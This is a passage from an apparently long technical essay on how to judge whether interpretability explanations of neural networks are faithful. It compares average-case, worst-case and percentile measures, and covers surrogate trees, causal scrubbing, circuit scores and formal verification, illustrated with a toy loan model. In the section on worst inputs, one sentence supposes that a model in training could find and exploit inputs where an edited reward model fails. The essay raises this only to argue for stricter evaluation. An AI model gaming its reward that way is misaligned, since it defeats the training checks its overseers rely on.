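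Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalise this problem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, all fit a simple model near the input, but differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the chosen family can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another, because every model in the family has an error of at least d at some input, and a neighbourhood can be chosen to include that input.

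Unless some simple model fits everywhere, the theorem rules out an explanation that is good in every neighbourhood, but it allows one that is good in the neighbourhood that matters. The question a person asks often helps to identify that neighbourhood. An applicant who wants to know what to change, for example, needs an explanation that holds for realistic changes in their circumstances, such as paying off debt or losing a job. The lender still has to state which neighbourhood the explanation covers.

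### Combining local explanations

Another objection is that correct explanations of single decisions may not add up to an understanding of the model. For the loan model they do, because anyone who collects its five sufficient reasons knows the decision for every applicant. Two cover every approval: high income with low debt, and high income with a long history and a job. Three cover every refusal: low income, high debt with a short history, and high debt with no job.

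This works because there are only five reasons and each states exactly where it applies. A model with many features may need more reasons than anyone could read. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users a small set of explanations for representative inputs, but such a set can miss a rule that affects few people. Linear weights are even harder to combine, because the two weights for "not" contradict each other unless the reader knows which sentences each one covers.

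The same difficulty arises inside language models. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features without reference to any particular prompt. These connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because they include many links that interfere with one another. Still, the team used them to explain how a model adds small numbers.

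## The case for judging by the average over inputs

Local explanations are hard to combine, and a lender that decides thousands of applications a year may want a single explanation that covers them all. Such an explanation will usually have exceptions. On the average-case view, each exception counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so the explanation's faithfulness depends on its expected error over a stated distribution of inputs.

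One attraction of this view is that anyone can estimate an average by sampling. Suppose a tester draws n applicants at random and counts how often the explanation and the model disagree. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the observed rate is within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least

1 − 2·exp(−2nε²).

A random sample of about 4,600 applicants is enough to estimate the average to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so the same sample size works for 16 kinds of applicant and for all the texts a language model might receive. Sampling is a poor way to find rare exceptions, though. With 20 features, there are 1,048,576 possible applicants. If an explanation is wrong about only one of them, a random sample of 4,600 will miss that applicant more than 99% of the time.

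Supporters of the average can accept this, because they don't want an explanation to account for every accident of training, such as a loan model's patternless answers for companies the lender never serves.

### Surrogate trees

The practice dates back to at least 1996, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. TREPAN can query the network on any input, including ones it generates itself, so it doesn't run short of examples near the bottom of the tree as ordinary tree-building algorithms do.

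TREPAN decides which end point of the tree to split next by calculating

reach × (1 − fidelity)

for each one. Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at that end point, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. Added up over all the end points, these products give the tree's expected error, so the algorithm always works on the place that contributes most to the average.

Suppose a tree for the loan model has so far split only on income and approves everyone with a high income. The low-income end point contributes no error. Half of all applicants reach the high-income end point, where the tree is wrong about three of the eight kinds of applicant, so it contributes 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. TREPAN would split there next. If it splits on debt, the tree becomes the two-feature rule, and the remaining error is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

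Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 splits and measured fidelity on examples they had held back from training.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

These are good results for such small trees, but the figures for promoters (the sites where cells start to copy a gene) show that a good average can hide poor agreement on the network's mistakes. The task has two possible answers, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the network is right three percentage points more often, so the tree is right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of examples. Since the network is wrong on only 9.4%,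 the tree fails to reproduce more than half of the network's mistakes, and someone who used it to look for them would miss most of them.

### The average score of a circuit

Circuit researchers also score explanations by averages. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. They propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Of the circuit's 26 attention heads, some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

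A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's and averaged the result over sentences generated from 15 templates. The average was 3.56 for the full model. It was 0.46 lower when the heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated, which gives the circuit its score of 87%.

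This average did not show whether the circuit was complete. When the team removed the three main copying heads, backup heads took over the copying and the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and some heads that reduce the preference for the right name, came within 0.1 of the full model's average, slightly closer than the 26-head circuit.

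Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two averages stayed close. When they removed heads at random, the simpler circuit failed and the 26-head circuit passed. But when they searched for the most damaging removals, they found sets of heads whose removal made the averages differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference. This test also averages over sentences, so it doesn't show how badly the circuit does on its worst sentence.

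### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether an explanation gets a network's internal steps right. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, while replacing one internal part's activity with the activity it has on a second input, the source. The tester then makes the same replacement in the explanation and checks whether the explanation and the network give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the outputs match.

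In the two-part loan model, one part computes whether an applicant has both a long history and a job. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that this part records only whether the history is long, and that the model checks employment later. This explanation predicts every decision correctly, so its fidelity is 100%. Suppose also that the base applicant has a high income, high debt, a short history and a job, while the source applicant has a long history and no job. When the part's output for the base is replaced with its output for the source, the explanation predicts an approval, because it combines the source's long history with the base's job. The model refuses the loan, because the part's output for the source is 0.

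The mistaken explanation disagrees with the model when the base has a high income and high debt (1/4 of pairs), the source has a long history (1/2), and only one of the two applicants has a job (1/2). This happens in 16 of the 256 pairs, so the mistaken explanation's accuracy is 93.75%, compared with 100% for the correct one. The test detects an error that fidelity doesn't detect, but the difference is small because most swaps don't affect the decision. Even the claim that the part does nothing would score 90.6% for this reason.

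An explanation is an exact causal abstraction of a network if the two match under every intervention in an agreed set. In practice the match is rarely exact. Approximate causal abstraction replaces this all-or-nothing test with a measure of how similar the two are under each intervention, a probability for each intervention, and a way to combine the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version that scores each intervention by whether the outputs match and averages the scores.

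An explanation with a middling average may be roughly right about every input or exactly right about only some of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran into this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They could locate each number separately up to the fourth of the model's 12 layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was partly accurate. The best hypothesis about partial sums was that the network had already added the first two numbers.

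Their solution is an explanation that applies different hypotheses to different inputs and leaves some inputs unexplained. An explanation with no internal steps is trivially faithful, so they also report its strength, which is the number of inputs that receive a hypothesis that has internal steps. Strength falls as the required accuracy rises. On the addition task and a logic task, the combined explanations were stronger than single hypotheses at every level of accuracy. A user learns more from this kind of result than from one average over all inputs, because it separates how many inputs the explanation covers from how accurate it is on them.

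*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier paper in the same line of research, requires 100% accuracy. It searches for the largest group of inputs in which swaps between any two members give the predicted result. The network is BERT, a language model, trained here to judge how two sentences are logically related. Nearly every step of the proposed explanation held exactly for a substantial group of inputs.

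### Causal scrubbing

The interventions above replace one intermediate result at a time. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed making all the replacements that a hypothesis allows at once. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from a hypothesis that assigns meanings to some parts of a model and treats the rest as unimportant. If it is correct, a part should work equally well with its activity from any other input that has the same meaning there. The method runs as follows:

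1. Draw a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the model's output. For each part that feeds into it and has a meaning under the hypothesis, draw a random input that shares that meaning with the reference. If the part supposedly records low debt, for example, the new applicant must have the same debt status.
3. For the unimportant parts, draw an input with no restriction.
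4. Treat each input from step 2 as a new reference and repeat the procedure one stage further back, until the model's own inputs are reached.
5. Run the model on this patchwork, measure the loss (how far its output is from the reference's correct answer), and average over many repetitions.

The result is the scrubbed loss. To put it on a common scale, the team compares it with the loss of the intact model and with a random loss, which they get by shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs:

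loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

Take the hypothesis that only income and debt matter to the loan model, and suppose the model's decisions are always correct. Scrubbing then has the same effect as resampling the output of the history-and-employment part, which gives an error rate of 9.4%. Shuffled decisions would be wrong 43.0% of the time, so the hypothesis recovers (43.0 − 9.4)/43.0 = 78% of the loss.

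This percentage can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not a share of anything. If the intact model has a loss of 1 and the random loss is 4, a scrubbed loss of 0.5 gives 117% and a scrubbed loss of 5 gives −33%. A value above 100% can occur when scrubbing disrupts something that was hurting the model's performance, and a negative value can occur when the scrubbed model does worse than shuffled outputs. The Redwood team describes the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and says that it means little as a fraction, although a value closer to 100% indicates a better match with the model's average loss.

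Comparing the scrubbed and intact models' outputs one input at a time would be a stricter test. The team chose the expected loss because part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and testing every output would require explaining what causes it. For example, a hypothesis about a network with random, untrained weights would have to reproduce all its outputs, even though the network does nothing interesting. They add that a hypothesis could pass even the stricter test and still be wrong about the model's internal workings.

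### A high score with a poor loss

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried the method on a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and no closing bracket comes before its matching opening bracket. They hypothesized that two attention heads check the count while a third checks the order. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When they added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, the figure rose to 93%. They then specified in more detail how the heads perform these checks.

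The second-to-last column of the table gives loss recovered. The row for a constant guess shows the result of assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced, which is the share of balanced strings in the data.

| Hypothesis or baseline | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of the count | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
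| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| The same, with details of the order | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Details of both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but its loss of 1.22 is more than twice that of a constant guess, which ignores the string. Any score below about 87% is worse than that guess. Scores on this scale run high because the intact model is nearly always certain of its answer, and shuffling turns many of those answers into confident mistakes, which raise this type of loss sharply.

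The hypothesis has some value despite the poor loss. The scrubbed model is overconfident for the same reason as the shuffled one, but it answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". However, a reader who sees only "72% recovered" would probably imagine a much better explanation. The percentages are more useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model, as when the team improved its account of the two counting heads.

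### Errors that cancel

Critics of average scores object that errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model sets interest rates, and half of all applicants have a long credit history. The correct rate is one point below a base rate for applicants with a long history and one point above it for those with a short one. The model adjusts for credit history by these amounts, but every rate it sets is two points too high. A researcher claims that the model ignores credit history.

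Scrubbing tests the claim by replacing each applicant's credit history with that of a random applicant. Half the time the history is the same as before, and the error stays at two points. A quarter of the time an applicant with a long history gets the rate for a short one, and the error grows to four. In the remaining quarter, the reverse happens and the error disappears. The average error is still two points, so the false claim recovers 100% of the loss.

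The circuit score used by Wang and colleagues is open to the same objection, because it compares one average with another. A circuit that preferred the right name by 7.2 on half the sentences and the wrong name by 1.0 on the other half would also average 3.1, and would also score 87%. In general, for a model f and an explanation g,

|E[f(x)] − E[g(x)]| ≤ E[|f(x) − g(x)|].

The left side can be zero even if f and g differ on every input, but the right side cannot. TREPAN's fidelity avoids this cancellation because it compares the tree with the network on each example before averaging. In the interest-rate example, comparing the scrubbed and intact models this way gives an average difference of one point. The Redwood team wanted to avoid this kind of comparison because it penalises a hypothesis for leaving noise unexplained.

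Another reply keeps the expected loss but changes the experiment. If a hypothesis is true, none of the replacements it permits should matter, so the tester can look for the permitted replacements that raise the error most instead of choosing them at random. To test the claim that the model ignores credit history, the tester can give everyone the short history of some other applicant. The error then rises to four points for applicants with a long history and stays at two for the rest. This raises the average from two points to three, and the false claim fails the test.

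The Redwood team itself considers some adversarial check of this kind important for avoiding false hypotheses. The search for damaging removals in GPT-2 small worked similarly and found gaps that random removals had missed. This kind of check still averages over inputs, so rare exceptions still count for little. The search may also fail to find the worst experiment, and the worst result gives little idea of how close a false hypothesis came to being right.

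### When the inputs change

An average also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a change in who applies can reverse the ranking of two explanations. If every applicant has a long credit history and a job, only four kinds of applicant remain, one for each combination of income and debt. If these are equally common, the two-feature rule's fidelity falls from 93.75% to 75%, because it is wrong about one of the four. The simpler rule "approve if income is high" is right about all four, so its fidelity rises from 81.25% to 100%.

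There is a limit to how much a known change can do. If D is the old distribution and D′ the new one, and no input is more than r times as common under D′ as under D, then

E_D′(f, g) = Σ D′(x) · d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ r · Σ D(x) · d(f(x), g(x)) = r · E_D(f, g).

Here each remaining kind of applicant goes from 1/16 of the total to 1/4, so r = 4 and the error can be at most 4 × 1/16 = 25%, which is the actual error. But if the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred under the old one, no such r exists, and the old average puts no limit on the error for those inputs.

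Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested explanations on such inputs. They trained small language models on correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket, then simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to direct its attention. When they kept only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

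Another simplification, which forced each prediction to put all its attention on a single bracket, failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. Good agreement on one new distribution therefore didn't guarantee good agreement on another.

The team found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of code. They trained the models on Java, and the simplified versions were less faithful on other programming languages. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement with the original model on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

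Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features a network represents most strongly, which may be enough for familiar inputs, but discards weaker ones that matter for unfamiliar inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how this can happen. In a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, the two strongest directions of its internal activity recovered the easy feature perfectly. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

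Circuit scores can change even with small variations in wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 that contain 5% of the model's connections. Higher scores are better. A circuit found on sentences with two names scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-name sentences, better than the circuit found on those sentences. Because all these scores are low, they show how sensitive the measure is to the choice of sentences, not that a good explanation fails when the sentences change.

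An explanation tested on one distribution can still lead to correct predictions about another. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They added a sentence that mentioned the second name again, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Adding another mention of the already repeated name did not have this effect. The team acknowledges that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also found that some of the circuit's heads attended to the extra mention, which their explanation did not cover.

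## The case for judging by the worst input

An average gives rare inputs little weight, but some claims about a model depend on them. The earlier explanation is wrong about only one of 1,048,576 possible applicants, so a lender might rely on it to promise a regulator that the model never approves anyone without a high income. The promise is false if the one exception is a low-income applicant whom the model approves. Many safety claims are also about what a model will never do. On the worst-case view, anyone who uses an explanation to support such a claim should judge the explanation by the input where it differs most from the model.

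Rare inputs can also become common once somebody has a reason to look for them. An opponent who chooses the inputs can keep submitting the worst one, which raises the average error to the worst-case error. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. If researchers edit the reward model based on a circuit, the model being trained may find and exploit the inputs where the edit fails. The paper acknowledges that this is speculation, since nobody yet relies on circuits in this way.

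### Prompts the model gets wrong

Like TREPAN's trees, a circuit can have a good average and still fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, one found by hand and three by automatic search. With mean ablation, the circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. In one test set, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them would lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement.

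Many of these mistakes come from parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add back to the hand-made circuit at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced fewer mistakes.

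Part of the gap may arise because a model often scores its answer only slightly above an alternative when it makes a mistake, so a small deviation in the circuit can change the answer. When the team compared mistakes with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, the gap shrank on several sets of science questions but remained in every circuit for name completion.

### A search through a million pairs

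Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits do worst. Two are in GPT-2 small. One of these is the name-completion circuit, and the other completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, reads a Python function and its partly written description, called a docstring, and predicts which parameter the description will cover next.

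For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gives a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, resampled everything outside the circuit from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output. They also drew another million pairs in which the two prompts matched more closely, as in the studies that found the circuits. In the name-completion task, for example, the matched prompts share a place and an object.

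| Task | Mean, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

When the full model is almost certain of one name, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million. In the worst pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives somebody a basketball. The model answers "Tiffany", while the circuit's first choice is "them".

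With unrestricted pairs, the average for name completion is poor enough to reveal a problem without the maximum. The matched pairs are a better argument for looking at the worst input, because their mean is only 0.59 but their maximum is more than 15 standard deviations higher. In one of the worst matched pairs, Jacob gives someone a necklace after an outing with Stephen. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

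Some of the failures follow a pattern. Six of the ten worst unrestricted pairs for name completion involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight objects in the data. This list alone is weak evidence, because all four pairs with a kiss use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, with different corrupted prompts. But a breakdown of the full sample by object also puts kisses and necklaces among the worst cases, along with a few combinations that are less romantic. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but active in romantic ones, though they did not identify those parts.

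On docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit outputs "file" in all seven, although the ordinary prompt has no such parameter. The later-year circuit does much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matches the model's. The two still diverge because a year such as 1694 leaves few valid answers, while the corrupted prompts use years ending in 01, after which almost any answer is valid.

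### Replacement networks under paraphrase

A similar search can test the features of a replacement network. We would expect the features that explain the model's activity to stay much the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), using sparse autoencoders and transcoders for models from five families. In each sentence, they chose a word with several meanings and changed the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word, and for a major one a language model rewrites the sentence.

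They recorded the model's activity at the chosen word for all the paraphrases and built a box around the results, with each coordinate ranging from its lowest recorded value to its highest. Then they searched the box for the point that most changed the list of the 20 most active features. They measured the overlap between the old and new lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 20 that share 15 features have an overlap of 15/25 = 0.6. The table gives averages over each model's layers.

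| Model and replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
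| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.13 means only about five of the 20 features remained. However, the box also contains combinations of values that no paraphrase produced, so real paraphrases may change the features less than the search did.

The model may also react to the rewording. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's processing does. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation can also have high overlap. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a replacement network that shows the same features for every input, so its overlap is always 1 although it reveals nothing about the model.

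For this reason they also compare the replacement network with the part of the model it replaces. For a transcoder T that stands in for an MLP layer M, they look for the smallest δ such that

‖M(h) − T(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in the box,

where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any coordinate. For an autoencoder, which only has to reproduce its input, h itself takes the place of M(h).

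### What a proof adds to a search

A search can miss the worst input, so the largest error it finds is only a lower limit on the worst-case error. A proof can supply an upper limit. Take the applicants who lack either a long credit history or a job. For all of them H ∧ E = 0, so the loan model's decision is

I ∧ (D ∨ 0) = I ∧ D,

which is exactly the two-feature rule. This line settles all 12 such kinds of applicant at once. If the lender added 16 features that the model ignores, there would be 786,432 kinds, and the same line would settle them too.

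For a neural network, a program called a verifier does the equivalent by computing the range of values each layer can produce from the permitted inputs. Where it cannot compute a range exactly, it uses a wider one. The resulting limit is always valid but may be much higher than the true worst-case error. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier for the upper limit on δ and a search for the lower one. In GPT-2, both limits rose towards the later layers, so the growing gap is not just a result of the verifier's wider ranges.

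The same calculation shows which features cannot drop out of the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value anywhere in the box.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6, with a penalty on the range of errors possible within the box. This reduced the certified upper limit on δ by about 90%. The average number of features active on an unaltered sentence also fell, from 74 to 14. But only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay there. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to paraphrase.

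Training for the worst case can also make an explanation less accurate close to the original input. In a further test where each coordinate could vary by the same fixed amount, retraining reduced the median certified limit from 320 to 95 when that amount was 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when the amount was 0.01.

### Input-robust circuits

Proofs can also cover circuits. If a circuit agrees with the model on one input, the agreement may be a coincidence. As *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, the circuit could compute a very different function that happens to have the same value there. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require agreement throughout a region Z, made up of all the inputs within a small distance of some examples. Let f be the full model and f_C(z; α) the output of a circuit C on input z when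 everything outside C has the fixed values α. The circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ if

‖f_C(z; α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Mean-ablating the history-and-employment part of the two-part loan model leaves a circuit that follows the two-feature rule. This circuit meets the definition with δ = 0 if Z contains only applicants who lack a long history, a job, or both. If Z contains all 16 kinds of applicant, the circuit fails the definition for any δ below 1.

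To test a circuit against the definition, Hadad and colleagues join it and the model into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier to check whether any input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. They start with the whole model and go through its parts one by one, removing a part whenever the verifier can certify the circuit without it. For comparison, they also ran the procedure checking only the example images. The last two columns give the share of circuits from this second procedure that held throughout the region, and the average time needed to find a certified circuit.

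| Task | Parts in the model | Parts kept, sampled | Parts kept, certified | Sampled circuits that held | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

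The certified circuits all stayed faithful, and most were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, which took less than a second to find. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because each sampled circuit had to match the model on only three images. Sampling might have done better if the check had included slightly altered copies of those images.

In the three classification tasks, the guarantee limits only the difference in the correct class's score, so a certified circuit could still score another class higher. On handwritten digits, the team also tried a criterion closer to the decision itself, which required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Seventy-three percent of the sampled circuits met this criterion.

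A related certificate covers ablation with any activations the omitted parts can have on inputs in the region, not just one fixed α. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the task and the type of ablation. Certified circuits were about the same size, or smaller for handwritten digits.

### Certified circuits

The phrase "certified circuit" can also refer to a different guarantee. Search methods find a circuit from a set of examples, and changing a few examples may change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this instability. Its certificate concerns which parts belong to the circuit, and doesn't guarantee that the circuit agrees with the model on any input.

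Their method runs an existing search 1,000 times, each time on a random selection of the examples. In the standard setting for images, it drops each example with a probability of 60%. It keeps the parts that appear in more than 95% of runs, allowing for sampling error, and leaves out those that are undecided. If p is the probability of dropping an example and τ the required share of runs, the certificate covers r changes to the examples, where r is

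log(1.5 − τ) / log p

rounded down. Here log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the certificate covers the addition, removal or replacement of a single example. With more examples and other settings, the team reached 59 changes.

Strictly, Anani and colleagues guarantee that a part still appears in most runs, though they describe this as a guarantee that the part stays in the circuit. Suppose a part appears in every run until someone adds an example that always makes the search reject it. The method drops the new example 60% of the time, so the part appears in 60% of runs, which is still a majority, but counts as undecided.

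The method works on much larger models than a verifier can handle, including GPT-2 small and the image networks ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16. For name completion, the certified circuit kept 13% of GPT-2's connections, while the circuit from the ordinary search kept 30%. Both answered every test prompt correctly. For ordinary photographs, certified circuits for single classes were 95% accurate with 34% of ResNet-101's channels, while uncertified circuits were 83% accurate with 70% of the channels.

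However, a circuit can be accurate on the task without being faithful to the network. On a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%, so the circuits must have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of those photographs. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit could have scored 100% by answering "crocodile" every time.

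### Which inputs to permit

One objection to judging by the worst input is that this input may never occur, such as an application from a company to a lender that serves only private individuals. The worst-case error also cannot rank imperfect explanations of yes/no decisions, since it is 1 for both the two-feature loan rule and "refuse everyone".

Testers can exclude inputs that cannot occur, but the result then depends on which inputs they exclude. Hadad and colleagues varied how far each pixel of a handwritten digit could change. Raising the limit from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average size of the certified circuits from 14.5 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. The guarantee then covered a wider region, but the explanation was nearly the whole network.

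The choice of which prompt pairs to allow can also reverse a comparison between circuits. The name-completion circuit had a higher mean and maximum divergence than the docstring circuit with unrestricted pairs, but lower values with matched pairs.

The explanation or its purpose can help determine which inputs to permit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their unrestricted pairs by arguing that the place and the object play no role in the published account of name completion. If that account is complete, a corrupted prompt with a different place and object should do no extra damage. If the purpose is to support a safety claim, the set should include any input an attacker could submit, even if ordinary users never would.

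Another objection is that verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model. The largest network for which Hadad and colleagues certified circuits has 72 filters. Ladner and Althoff certify replacement networks in language models with over a billion parameters, but only one layer at a time, and they use recorded activity to set the box of inputs that each certificate covers. Combining these certificates into one for the whole model would require showing that every output a layer can produce lies inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this.

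Adversarial searches scale better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into small components. During training, an optimiser searches for the most damaging way to ablate the components that supposedly don't matter, and the method adjusts the components to withstand it. This is a stricter test than the random ablations used in an earlier version, but it isn't a proof, because the optimiser may not find the most damaging combination.

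### Percentiles as a middle course

Percentiles offer a middle ground between the average and the maximum. The 95th percentile of the error is the level that 95% of cases stay at or below. For the two-feature loan rule, the 90th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1, because the rule is wrong about 6.25% of applicants. Percentiles can show whether a failure is widespread or rare. With matched pairs, the name-completion circuit's divergence was at most 1.65 in 95% of cases and at most 5.34 in all but one case in 10,000, so the maximum of 8.83 is rare. With unrestricted pairs, by contrast, half of all cases were above 5.12.

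Unlike a maximum, a percentile can be bounded with a modest random sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove an exact result for this. Let x_p be the true level that a share p of cases do not exceed. Draw n independent cases, sort their errors and take the k-th smallest. The probability that this value is at least x_p is

P(B ≤ k − 1),

where B is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p.

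For p = 0.95 and n = 59, the tester can use the largest of the 59 errors (k = 59) as the estimate. It is too low only if all 59 random cases come from the lower 95%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the largest error is at least the true 95th percentile. That error may be far above the percentile, but a bigger sample gives a closer estimate. With 1,282 cases, the tester can use the sample's 96th percentile and keep the same confidence. A similarly close estimate of the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236 cases.

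The result requires independent cases, but the million unrestricted pairs are not independent because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. Under the cautious assumption that they count as only 1,000 independent cases, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper limit on the true 95th percentile with about 92% confidence.

A percentile still depends on how often each input occurs, and it does not limit the errors above it. Even if the 99.99th percentile of the error is zero, an explanation can be wrong about 104 of 1,048,576 equally likely applicants. This may be acceptable to a lender whose applicants fill in the form once and truthfully, but not to one whose applicants can keep changing their answers until the model approves them.

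## How the simplicity of an explanation is measured

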